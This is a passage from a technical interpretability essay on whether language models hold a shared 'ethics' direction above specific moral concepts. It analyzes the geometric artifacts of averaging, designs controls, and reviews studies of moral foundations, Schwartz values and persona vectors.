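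They therefore also required the vectors of both parent and child to align with the direction of a probe trained to detect when the child's latent is active. Their Tree SAE lets a child fire only with its assigned parent and trains the two to reconstruct activations together. It produced many more pairs that met both requirements, though some of its pairs still failed and many of its latents were never active. The second requirement would probably exclude the latent for questions as a parent of fraud. But it selects parents that align with their children, so that alignment cannot also count as evidence that the model nests fraud under harm.

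## How to test for a general ethics direction without building it in

The experiments on nouns used WordNet, where lexicographers had already sorted the words into kinds. Moral concepts have no such agreed classification, and some may not fit into one. Anyone looking for a general ethics direction therefore has to decide what structure to look for, and then make sure that the estimation method did not create that structure.

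### Do moral concepts form a tree?

Blackmail is a kind of coercion, because it involves a threat. It is often also a violation of privacy, because the threat is to reveal a secret. Park and colleagues define a child as a set of tokens inside its parent's set, which allows a concept to have two parents, but in a tree it has only one. Suppose that coercion is (3, 2, 0), privacy violation is (3, 0, 2) and blackmail is (3, 2, 2). Blackmail minus coercion is (0, 0, 2), and blackmail minus privacy violation is (0, 2, 0). Each difference is orthogonal to the parent subtracted, but blackmail now has two child-specific parts instead of one. The simplex result also requires concepts to be mutually exclusive, and coercion and privacy violation are not.

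WordNet has the same problem on a smaller scale. Park and colleagues note that some of its concepts have several parents, and used one parent for each. Nava and Wyart turned WordNet into a tree by choosing the parents that put each word as far as possible from the root. For blackmail, such a choice would determine whether the experiment was about coercion or privacy.

The word "kill" raises a different difficulty because some of its uses are harmless, such as killing a process, which means stopping a computer program. The theory identifies a concept with a fixed set of tokens, all of which have the same dot product with the concept's vector. If the set for violence includes "kill", adding the violence vector at the last layer multiplies the odds of "kill" against a neutral word by the same factor in a software manual as in a thriller. If the set excludes "kill", the vector doesn't capture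 the word's violent use in the thriller. Activations can distinguish the two uses, but a test can show that they do only if it includes both.

Honesty and dishonesty are opposites that moral taxonomies often put under one heading, as they do with care and harm. One could equally group honesty with kindness as virtues, and dishonesty with cruelty as vices. Suppose the four coordinates stand for moral relevance, truthfulness, care, and good versus bad:

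- honesty = (3, 2, 0, 1)
- dishonesty = (3, 2, 0, −1)
- kindness = (3, 0, 2, 1)
- cruelty = (3, 0, 2, −1)

This is a grid, in which topic and verdict vary independently. Honesty minus dishonesty and kindness minus cruelty are both (0, 0, 0, 2), so they are parallel. If truthfulness and care were instead branches of a tree, the theorem would make these two contrasts orthogonal, because adding the honesty vector must not change the odds between kindness and cruelty.

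The choice of examples in the grid also affects the parent. The average of all four vectors is (3, 1, 1, 0), which has no good-versus-bad component. Averaging only dishonesty and cruelty gives (3, 1, 1, −1), where that component is −1. Safety taxonomies list only violations, so a general harm direction estimated from them could mix moral relevance with badness.

Cruelty is also difficult because it combines an evaluation with a good deal of description, and Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, uses it as an example of such a concept. If cruelty were badness plus a description, such as causing suffering with indifference, subtracting the vector for badness would leave the description. Some philosophers deny that such concepts can be separated into these two parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* reports a proposal by Edward Harcourt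 and Alan Thomas that "brutal" is related to "bad" as "red" is to "colored". Being red is not being colored plus having some feature other than redness.

If the evaluative and descriptive components of a thick concept can't be separated, the concept has no independent remainder, and the theory's assumption that it has one fails. A researcher could still subtract the parent vector from the child vector and get a remainder, so they would have to check what it detects, for example whether it responds to a neutral report of a painful operation. Willemsen and Reuter's *Separability and the Effect of Valence. An Empirical Study of Thick Concepts* is the first empirical study of whether the two components separate in ordinary language, which is also what language models learn from.

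Moral concepts therefore probably don't form a single tree, but they could still share a common component. The direction for blackmail could contain a general harm vector even though blackmail falls under two kinds of harm, and editing that vector could still affect it. The claim to test is that the directions for different moral concepts all contain the same general vector in similar amounts.

### Three ways to create a parent by arithmetic

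The easiest way to estimate a general moral direction is to average the directions for specific concepts. Given directions d₁ to dₖ for k concepts, the average is

p = (d₁ + … + dₖ) / k,

and the child-specific parts are sᵢ = dᵢ − p. These parts sum to kp − kp = 0, so their average dot product with p is exactly 0. If the directions also have equal lengths and equal pairwise cosines, each dᵢ has the same dot product with p. All the products sᵢ · p are then equal, and since they average to 0, each one is 0.

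None of this depends on what the concepts are, so the made-up "bleggs" in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* satisfy the theorem when their vector is an average.

When the pairwise cosines differ, the angles do carry some information. For directions of length one,

sᵢ · p = ((k − 1) / k) (rᵢ − r),

where rᵢ is the average cosine between concept i and the others, and r is the average over all pairs. A positive value means that a concept is more typical of the group than average. But the formula contains only the difference between rᵢ and r, so the angles can be right whether the concepts have nearly everything in common or nothing.

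The second artifact is similarity between parent and child. An average contains a share of every direction that went into it. For k directions of length one with pairwise cosine r, both dᵢ · p and |p|² equal (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Dividing the first by the length of p gives

cos(dᵢ, p) = √[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k].

For seven unrelated concepts, the cosine between each concept's direction and the average of all seven is about √(1/7), or 0.38. That is about 17 times the typical cosine between random directions in 2,048 dimensions, so comparing it with random directions would make it look like strong evidence for a parent concept.

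The table shows how the result depends on the number of concepts. In the last two columns, the parent is the average of the other concepts only, which gives a cosine of r√[(k − 1) / (1 + (k − 2)r)].

| Number of concepts | Child included, r = 0 | Child included, r = 0.25 | Child left out, r = 0 | Child left out, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.41 |
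| 14 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 55 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 |

A related statistic is the share of variance along the first principal component of a set of directions. Reblitz-Richardson points out that for k directions with roughly equal pairwise cosines r, this share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k, the square of the cosine above. The formula predicted the observed share to within 0.01 in three sets of probes. A dominant first component is therefore not additional evidence beyond the average cosine.

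The third artifact comes from the neutral texts. Suppose the average activation is mᵢ on texts about concept i and n on one set of neutral texts that serves every concept. The directions are then mᵢ − n and mⱼ − n. If mᵢ, mⱼ and n all have length one and are orthogonal to one another, then

(mᵢ − n) · (mⱼ − n) = n · n = 1.

Each direction has length √2, so the cosine between any two is 1/2. This overlap comes entirely from −n, the only term they share. If n is twice as long as the other vectors, the cosine rises to 4/5. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.53 for non-moral concepts with a shared baseline, close to the 1/2 for equal lengths.

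The three artifacts can also combine. If seven unrelated concepts were measured against the same neutral texts, each would have a cosine of about 0.76 with their average, and their specific parts would be orthogonal to it. Leaving the tested concept out of the average would lower the cosine only to 0.65, because the concepts would still share a baseline. If Shang and colleagues included the children in the parents' averages, the first two artifacts could explain the right angles they found and part of the similarity between parents and children.

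Even without neutral texts, a common offset can distort cosines. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compared the raw geometry of words across models and found that a shared mean direction dominated the cosines. Subtracting the mean raised the agreement between model families from 0.498 to 0.885, so in this case the offset had hidden a similarity rather than created one.

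### Estimating a parent that could have failed to appear

A matched baseline, which pairs each moral text with a neutral text of the same topic, length and sentence structure, fixes the third artifact. The direction for concept i becomes mᵢ − nᵢ, so the construction does not give all the directions a common vector. The neutral texts must be free of moral content, because Reblitz-Richardson found that moral content left in them raised the cosines between moral concepts.

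The texts should also cover cases that don't fit neatly into the concept hierarchy. For violence, the neutral texts should include harmless uses of "kill", and the violent texts should include acts described without typical words for violence. For honesty, researchers should compute separate directions from examples of honest and dishonest conduct, so that they can tell a direction for moral relevance from one for badness.

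To avoid the first two artifacts, researchers have to estimate the parent direction from categories other than the one under test. To test fraud, for example, they would estimate a harm direction from violence, privacy violation and other categories, and leave out every text about fraud. Some categories overlap, so researchers testing blackmail should also remove blackmail examples from the coercion and privacy texts so that those examples don't influence the parent direction.

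Leaving the child out of the average creates a smaller problem. An average of six categories still contains one-sixth of each category's specific part, which makes the estimated parent too long. If seven directions each contain the same common vector in full and have pairwise cosines of 0.25, subtracting the estimated parent from the left-out child gives a vector whose cosine with that parent is about −0.22. A researcher expecting a right angle would wrongly reject a true hierarchy.

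One way around this is to divide the other categories into two separate groups and estimate a parent from each, p_A and p_B. The number of copies of the parent in child d is then approximately

(d · p_A) / (p_A · p_B).

If the specific parts are orthogonal to one another and to the common vector c, both products equal |c|², so the ratio is 1. For example, suppose fraud is (3, 2, 0, 0), and p_A and p_B come from violence, (3, 0, 2, 0), and privacy violation, (3, 0, 0, 2). The ratio is then 9/9 = 1. If the child is instead a privacy violation at (0.5, 0, 0, 2), and p_A and p_B come from fraud and violence, the ratio is 1.5/9, or about 0.17.

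The cosine between p_A and p_B is measured before the ratio, because the ratio is meaningful only if p_A and p_B clearly have something in common. Otherwise, the denominator is near zero and the ratio can take any value.

Estimating directions from few texts adds noise, which lowers the cosines between them. If each of two estimated directions has a cosine of 0.8 with its true direction, and their errors are independent, the cosine between them will be about 0.64 times the true value. A low cosine is therefore evidence against a shared component only if the directions are stable when one resamples the texts.

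### Moral, emotional or merely evaluative

A parent estimated this way might still not represent ethics. Moral texts tend to be emotional and usually invite approval or disapproval. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), adding pride to the description of an act moved a model's rating of the act one way and adding fear moved it the other, though the act was unchanged. Adding remorse made the model rate acts as more acceptable. A direction that varies with such feelings would be shared by many moral concepts without being specific to them.

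A fair test therefore needs two comparison sets, each built like the moral texts, with its own neutral twins. One would consist of emotional texts that raise no moral question, about events such as winning a race or losing a pet to old age. The other would cover non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral set included tense, grammatical number and sentiment, which are a useful check on the method, but nobody would expect them to share a parent. Kinds of etiquette or kinds of bad workmanship would make a harder comparison, because each group, like the moral concepts, belongs together and calls for a judgment.

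Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, made this harder kind of comparison in 14 open models. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens. Some pairs were moral, such as "comforting" or "mocking" a crying child. Others concerned prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the use of evidence, such as "greeting" or "avoiding" the host at a party. A third group described better or worse things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept 227. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 on a moral rating scale from 0 to 3, and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2.

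Liga and colleagues had already selected ten attention heads in each model that affected moral verdicts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. To measure a head's effect, the researchers copied its output from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one and recorded how much the verdict changed. They then calculated the selected ten heads' share of the total effect of all heads.

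In the first experiment, which used descriptive control phrases with different wording, this share was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large for moral pairs as for controls in 13 of the 14 models. The apparent specialization in morality disappeared when the controls were new pairs about other norms, in the same wording as the moral pairs. The ratio was then 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Without "morally", the heads' share was also as large for phrases in which something good or bad simply happened to a person.

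They also found a single direction that shifted moral, non-moral and descriptive judgments alike in all 14 models, which fits the grid better than a tree of separate moral branches. The experiment did not test nesting directly, because it did not measure whether moral concepts contain a common vector. But the result makes an evaluative parent more plausible than a purely ethical one. Editing such a parent might change how a model judges bad manners or a badly built chair, as well as fraud.

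The models still distinguished morality from other norms. In seven of the eight models that Liga and colleagues tested this way, removing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 percent and affected verdicts about other norms less or not at all.

The test also needs to control for cue words. Liga and colleagues found 91 sparse autoencoder features in a small Llama model that separated moral from neutral prompts, but most of the features' apparent response to moral content was a response to the word "morally". Replacing "morally" with "typically" at the end of the moral prompts lowered the features' average activation from 0.150 to 0.007, and adding "morally" to the neutral prompts raised it from 0.001 to 0.096.

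### What to shuffle

Shuffling labels shows what a method produces when there is nothing to find, but the choice of labels matters. Randomly swapping "moral" and "neutral" within each pair of twin texts should remove both the common component and the specific parts, so any cosines that remain high come from the method. Shuffling the category labels among the moral texts, so that a text about fraud may be labeled as violence, keeps the common component and removes the specific parts. If the real categories look no different from these shuffled ones, the model may have a general moral direction but no distinct child directions.

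A shuffle test cannot give a significant result when there are too few possible groupings. Six moral foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so comparing the predicted grouping with all the others cannot give a p-value below 0.10. Fourteen categories can form two groups of seven in 1,716 ways, which is enough to make a significant result possible.

A shuffle can also make the comparison too easy, because it destroys more than the structure being tested. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* reports an overlap of 0.698 between the leading directions of different model families, against 0.025 for shuffled words. But a control that randomized only the direction in which each word moved the representation, and kept the distance, gave an overlap of 0.636, so only about 9 percent of the original overlap was above this control.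 Similarly, a shuffle that removes the emotional tone of moral texts along with their moral content cannot show which of them produced the result, so the comparison sets are still needed.

Components chosen for their strong response to one set of moral texts will tend to respond more strongly to other moral texts too, even if they have nothing to do with morality. Liga and colleagues checked for this by repeating the selection with non-moral norms. If the components chosen that way respond more strongly to non-moral norms by as large a margin, the difference comes from the selection.

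### Editing along the parent

The last part of the test is to intervene on a parent direction estimated without data from the child concept being tested. To test fraud, a researcher would estimate the harm direction from the other categories, steer or ablate along it, and measure the effects.

The first is reach, meaning whether the edit changes how the model handles fraud, and by about as much as it changes how the model handles the categories that went into the parent. Liga and colleagues scored verdicts by adding up the probabilities of 14 favorable words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 unfavorable ones. That score would suit a parent that represents badness, but if the parent represents moral relevance, it would be better to measure whether the model still treats the case as a moral matter.

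The second test is whether the odds among siblings stay the same. A prompt could describe a case and end with "This is a case of", and the researcher would compare the odds of "fraud" against "violence" before and after the edit, giving the spread of the changes as much weight as their average. Liga and colleagues used a similar prompt, "is a matter of", after five examples. The models gave the highest probability to the annotators' category 81 to 92 percent of the time, so the method can work.

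Repeating the edits along random directions of equal length, and along the emotional parent, would show how much change to expect from any disturbance. Reblitz-Richardson's preliminary interventions on moral foundations had no random control, and the largest effects came at strengths that pushed activations outside their normal range. These interventions therefore provide little evidence about whether the model uses those directions.

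### Results for and against nesting

With these controls in place, each measurement can favor either side.

| Measurement | Evidence for nesting | Evidence against nesting |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two parents from separate categories, with matched baselines | Clearly above the values for both comparison sets | No higher than for the comparison sets |
| Copies of the parent in each left-out child | Close to 1 for nearly every child | Close to 0 for many children, or very uneven |
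| Size of the moral parent in emotional texts and texts about other norms | Much smaller than in moral texts | About as large as in moral texts |
| Real categories compared with shuffled ones | Distinct specific parts | No difference |
| Effect of editing the parent on a left-out child | Similar to the effect on other children and larger than for random directions | Little effect, or an effect only on the categories used to estimate the parent |
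| Odds among siblings after the edit | Nearly unchanged, with a small spread | Large shifts, even if they average out |

The table omits the test for a right angle between a parent and a child's specific part, because averaging alone can produce one. The ratio of copies tests the same prediction without this problem.

Some combinations of results would support only part of the claim. If the parent direction were as strong in emotional texts as in moral ones, moral concepts might still be nested, but under emotion or evaluation instead of ethics. If the geometry fit the claim but editing the parent had no effect, the model might represent the parent without using it, or later layers might recover the same information from the children's specific parts. If the edit changed every child even though their directions had nothing in common, it would probably be acting on a later step, such as the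 decision to refuse.

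## What has been measured for moral foundations and virtues

The claim that a language model has one direction for morality is older than the work on concept hierarchies. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, reported such a direction in BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. In 2026, Reblitz-Richardson and Yu and colleagues estimated separate directions for the moral foundations, and other researchers have done the same for values and character traits. There is fairly good evidence that the directions for the foundations share a component in three small models. Nobody has shown that this component is specifically moral, or that editing it changes every foundation.

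### One moral direction in BERT

Schramowski and colleagues turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and computed a vector for each verb from BERT's activations. They took the first principal component of these vectors, which accounted for about 26 percent of the variance, as the moral direction. An action's moral score was its projection onto this direction, scaled to run from −1 to 1. "Killing people" scored −1.0, for example, and "killing time" 0.4. Over 117 questions, the scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people online. Some scores were far from people's answers, such as the −0.6 for "eating meat", which most people online approved of.

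The result depended on the choice of verbs, which came from earlier lists of positive, neutral and negative actions. With random verbs, the first component accounted for only 15 percent of the variance, and its correlation with human answers was moderate at best. Another sentence encoder had several weaker components instead of one clear direction.

BERT's direction separates approved from disapproved actions, like the good-versus-bad coordinate in the earlier grid of honesty, dishonesty, kindness and cruelty. The direction is unlikely to represent moral relevance, because principal component analysis ordinarily subtracts the average, which removes whatever all the questions have in common. Schramowski and colleagues did not estimate separate directions for theft, lying and killing, so their result does not show whether such directions share a component.

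They used the score to filter GPT-2's output, dropping candidate words that would have made the text score too low. With toxic prompts, the probability of at least one toxic continuation fell from 71 to 31 percent. However, the filter only scores text with BERT and changes no activations in either model, so it does not test a parent-level edit.

### Six foundations in three OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B, three base models with no chat or safety training. OLMoE sends each token through 8 of the 64 small subnetworks in each layer. For each of the six foundations, he used 40 pairs of sentences generated by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one moral and one neutral sentence in each pair. He trained a probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other 8. The probes were almost perfectly accurate.

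He then built probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, register (how formal a text is), grammaticality, tense, grammatical number and topic. In a third set, he contrasted non-moral concepts with a single pool of 40 neutral texts. The table shows the mean cosine between directions at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B.

| Concepts | Neutral texts | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | Matched | 0.26 |
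| Six non-moral concepts | Matched | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts | Shared | 0.53 |

With matched baselines, the moral and non-moral sets differ by far more than the uncertainty from resampling the sentences. The non-moral probes also reached 100 percent accuracy, so their low cosine does not come from failed probes. In the bottom row, the shared baseline made unrelated concepts look twice as similar as the moral foundations do with matched baselines.

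By the earlier formula, when the cosine is 0.26, the common part is about a quarter of each direction's squared length, compared with 69 percent in the worked example of harm, fraud and violence. The share also depends on the method used to estimate the directions. At the first layer, the mean cosine was 0.41 with difference in means and 0.22 with probes.

Reblitz-Richardson published all 15 pairwise cosines between the six foundations at layer 7. He did not estimate a parent from five foundations and look for it in the sixth, but the cosines are enough to approximate the ratio of copies described earlier. For each foundation, the approximate ratio is its average cosine with the other five divided by the average cosine among those five. The ratio is 1 if all six contain the common part in equal proportion.

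| Foundation | Cosine with the other five | Cosine among the other five | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.230 | 0.278 | 0.8 |
| Fairness | 0.256 | 0.265 | 1.0 |
| Liberty | 0.270 | 0.258 | 1.0 |
| Loyalty | 0.286 | 0.250 | 1.1 |
| Authority | 0.286 | 0.250 | 1.1 |
| Sanctity | 0.243 | 0.272 | 0.9 |

None of the foundations resembles the earlier privacy violation example, which had a ratio of 0.17 and barely contained its parent. This is the best available evidence for nesting among moral concepts. Its limitation is that all directions here have length one, so the ratios compare the common part's share of each direction, not its absolute size.

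The other two models gave similar results. The mean cosine ranged across layers from 0.19 to 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B and from 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE. All three models come from the same developer and were trained on similar text, so models trained on a different mixture could give different results. Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five dimensions at every layer, but he points out that six random directions also span five dimensions once their average is subtracted.

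It is less clear whether the common component represents emotional charge or judgment of any kind. Only one of the non-moral concepts, sentiment, has much to do with feelings. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones, but did not run it. Liga and colleagues found that one direction shifts both moral and non-moral judgments, which strengthens the concern that the common component is not specific to morality.

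### When the common component appears

The developer of OLMo-2 1B published copies of the model from early in its training. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the six directions in 37 of them and averaged the cosines over layers 6 to 15, where the directions were most stable.

| Training step | Mean cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
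| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The common component forms as the model learns to predict text and to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. The low value at step 0 suggests that neither the architecture nor the probing method creates it. The later decline from 0.34 to 0.29 suggests that the foundations become somewhat more distinct.

This order fits Nava and Wyart's account, in which broad groups of words produce the strongest patterns and finer distinctions produce weaker ones. But their theory describes the final vectors rather than the order of learning, and Reblitz-Richardson did not track the non-moral concepts during training.

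### Groups of foundations

Reblitz-Richardson compared the grouping that moral foundations theory predicts (care, fairness and liberty against loyalty, authority and sanctity) with the nine other ways to split the six foundations into two groups of three. The predicted grouping ranked no higher than fourth at any layer of OLMo-2 1B, with p-values from 0.40 to 0.80. He found no evidence for the predicted groups but can't rule them out, because a test with only ten groupings could not have reached significance.

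At layer 7, the three highest cosines, 0.32 to 0.33, are between loyalty, authority and liberty, although the theory puts liberty in a different group from the other two. These cosines may be high because stories of oppression and of disobedience both involve people in power, and so use many of the same words. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the arrangement to patterns in the training text, though he did not count words to check. When he clustered the directions, care and sanctity were the most consistent pair, at 10 of 16 layers.

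He also clustered OLMo-2 7B's activations on moral sentences without using the labels. Agreement between these clusters and the foundations peaked at 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A trained probe can easily detect the foundations, but they are not the main way the activations differ between sentences.

### Moral dilemmas

A dilemma between two foundations is a natural case of a concept with two parents. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's examples, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would prolong the patient's agony by hours, which sets care against authority. He trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, using 20 such scenarios per pair.

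He measured the share of each dilemma direction's squared length that lies in the plane spanned by its two foundations' directions. The share would be 1 if the dilemma's direction were purely a mixture of the two. At the best layer for each dilemma, it averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes spanned by two unrelated foundations. Choosing the best layer inflates the result, and averaging over all layers gives 0.091 and 0.039.

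The dilemma directions therefore overlap only slightly with their own foundations. Widening the plane to include all six foundation directions raised the share of squared length it captured only from 0.091 to 0.109, so ablating all six would leave about nine-tenths of a typical dilemma direction's squared length. Some of the remainder comes from writing style, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the other moral sentences are plain statements. Some is probably noise, since each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs.

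Pairs of dilemmas that shared a moral foundation had a mean cosine of 0.273 at layer 13, compared with 0.196 for pairs that shared none. The similarity between pairs with no shared foundation could reflect a general moral component, but it could also come from the narrative style or the presence of a conflict.

### How far the directions carry over

The foundation directions worked well as detectors on the dilemmas, where the probe directions ranked the moral text above its neutral twin in more than 95 percent of pairs. The foundation directions agreed less well with directions from independently written texts. Reblitz-Richardson estimated new directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 moral vignettes, five per foundation, that psychologists had written and validated. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same foundation was only 0.07 for authority and was highest for liberty, at 0.21.

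Different foundations estimated from his original sentences by the same method had a mean cosine of 0.41 with one another. Two different foundations from one set of texts therefore tended to be more similar than the same foundation from two sets. Estimates from five vignettes are noisy, and this comparison used a shared baseline, which inflates cosines within a set. Even so, an edit along a direction from one collection of moral texts might miss much of the same foundation in another. The vignettes gave cosines of 0.42 to 0.62 between foundations, but this is little evidence of a parent concept because unrelated concepts had a cosine of 0.53 when estimated with a shared baseline.

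In his preliminary edits to OLMo-2 7B, ablating a foundation's direction disrupted continuations about that foundation more than continuations about the others, and the gap was larger in later layers. These figures lack a random control. They also give only the gap, not the change in the other foundations, so they do not show how far an edit to care would spread to loyalty. He did not edit the common component itself.

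### Five foundations in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues covered many more models. They used seven from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. For every foundation except liberty, they used GPT-5-mini to expand the psychologists' vignettes to about 200 scenarios and computed a direction as a difference in means. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation.

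In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation projected further along its direction than control posts did, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest separation, a post about a foundation outranked a control post 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. The two groups overlap too much to be highly separable in the ordinary sense, although Yu and colleagues describe the foundations that way. They also chose the best layer for each foundation using the same posts, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

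Chat training increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. In some layers, posts about a foundation projected less far along the direction than control posts, the opposite of the expected result. Chat training cut the share of such layers from 33 to 4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. A parent direction estimated in a base model may therefore need to be re-estimated after chat training.

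Yu and colleagues also compared the foundations with one another. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, no more than 0.27 standard deviations apart. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, loyalty and authority were 0.07 apart, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart. Like Reblitz-Richardson, they did not find the theory's two groups, and both studies found loyalty and authority especially similar. The results for sanctity are less consistent, since Reblitz-Richardson often found it clustered with care.

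Yu and colleagues looked one level below the foundations, for sparse autoencoder features aligned with each foundation's direction. They report that in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, care splits into features for physical suffering and emotional distress. The evidence for physical suffering is clear enough, since one feature responds to graphic descriptions of injury and atrocity. But their table lists the feature they cite for emotional distress as one for organizational management, under authority. Other features in the table respond to collective tragedies, environmental damage and advice on compassion, so care seems to have several parts. They did not measure whether those parts share a vector for care.

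### Steering with the foundation directions

Yu and colleagues steered each model along each foundation's direction and had it fill in a questionnaire on moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

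The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it looks because they tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest positive slope among those with a good linear fit. A small push along almost any direction produces a roughly linear change, so a random direction would probably have a positive slope in at least one of the dozens of layers. They report no comparison with random directions. They also scored only the matching foundation, so a care vector that raised all five scores would count as much of a success as one that raised care alone. Scores for the other four foundations would have been the most informative about nesting.

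Their test on other questionnaires is more informative, because they fixed the layer beforehand. They steered the models along the difference between care and authority and measured agreement with values from a separate theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Steering towards care should raise benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and lower tradition and conformity. Across six such predictions in 14 models, scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76 percent). These cases are not independent, because some scores are averages of others. A seventh prediction, that models would describe themselves as more liberal, held in only 4 models. The difference between care and authority leaves out whatever the two share, so this experiment is evidence about how sibling concepts differ, not about their parent.

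### Why separable foundations can still share a parent

Yu and colleagues argue that their results favor several distinct moral foundations over the theory that morality reduces to perceived harm. Reblitz-Richardson measured something different, so the positive cosines in that study don't necessarily contradict this argument.

Yu and colleagues computed some of their vectors by contrasting each foundation with the others. This removes whatever the foundations share, as subtracting violence from fraud did in the earlier example. If there are five foundations and their specific parts are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between any two of these vectors is −0.25, regardless of how large the shared part is.

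For many of their analyses, they instead contrasted each foundation with breaches of social convention, such as odd but harmless behavior. This contrast keeps what moral violations share with one another but not with those breaches. It removes any general sense that someone has behaved badly, which may be a large part of the parent concept if Liga and colleagues are right about general evaluation. The vectors also share a baseline, so positive cosines between them would not be clear evidence of a parent either.

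The distances between foundations have the same limitation. The large gap between sanctity and authority means that the parts specific to each differ, as a hierarchy with distinct children requires, but it is not evidence for or against a common component. The question of pluralism remains open because the subtraction would have largely removed any single dimension of harm common to all foundations.

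### Schwartz's values

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a value hierarchy. Schwartz's theory places values on a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. It also sorts the values into families and larger groups. Many of the values, such as achievement and pleasure, are not moral virtues.

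Abootorabi and colleagues collected about 26,000 questions, each with a neutral answer and an answer that expresses one of 20 values. They used several methods to extract a steering vector for each value, then correlated the cosines between vectors with the theory's predictions. The table gives rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Source of the vectors | Circle, base model | Family tree, base model | Circle, chat model | Family tree, chat model |
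|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Training on outputs (BiPO) | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

These results somewhat support the idea that related values have similar vectors, especially before chat training. They are weak evidence for a tree, because values in the same family are also neighbors on the circle, so a circle alone would produce a positive correlation with the tree. The circle also fits better than the tree for both of the best methods. The 190 pairs of values come from only 20 vectors, so the very small p-values that Abootorabi and colleagues report overstate the certainty.

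More importantly, they subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before computing the cosines. This removes any component that all the values share, much as contrasting foundations with one another does. They did not estimate vectors for the families or test whether each value's specific part is orthogonal to its family's vector. Their data could support a better test, because every question has its own neutral answer. One could compute the cosines without subtracting the average to see whether the values share a component. One could also leave out each value in turn, estimate a parent vector from the rest, and check whether the omitted value's vector contains it.

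Vectors trained directly on the model's outputs steered about as well as the others, but their arrangement had almost no relation to the theory, so successful steering towards a value is not evidence that its vector contains a parent. Methods whose vectors matched the circle more closely had more predictable side effects, strengthening compatible values and weakening opposing ones. Editing a parent should instead move all of its children in the same direction.

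Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found another possible source of a common component. They estimated two directions for each of ten Schwartz values, one from a model's ordinary answers and one from its answers under a system prompt to hold that value. The two directions overlapped, but the part found only in the prompted direction made models more compliant with instructions in general, including those meant to get around their safety training. Researchers who estimate directions for ten virtues by prompting a model to adopt each one could therefore find a shared direction for obeying prompts and mistake it for virtue.

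### Character traits and virtues

No published study appears to have tested whether directions for virtues such as honesty, courage and compassion contain a common vector for virtue. Work on directions for character traits, often called persona vectors, covers a similar subject but has a different design.

Some of this work covers a single trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computed a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B by subtracting the average activation on non-altruistic responses from the average on altruistic ones. Without vectors for other virtues, there is nothing to compare it with. The subtraction also cancels moral relevance, as honesty minus dishonesty did in the earlier grid, so virtue vectors built this way could share a direction for goodness but not one for moral relevance.

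*PERSONA* (2026) reports cosines of 0.751 between the traits calm and dependable, −0.714 between calm and careless, and 0.635 between outgoing and careless. A general direction for desirable traits would explain the first two values but not the third, since outgoing is usually a compliment and careless is not. The paper attributes these patterns to stereotypes in the training text.

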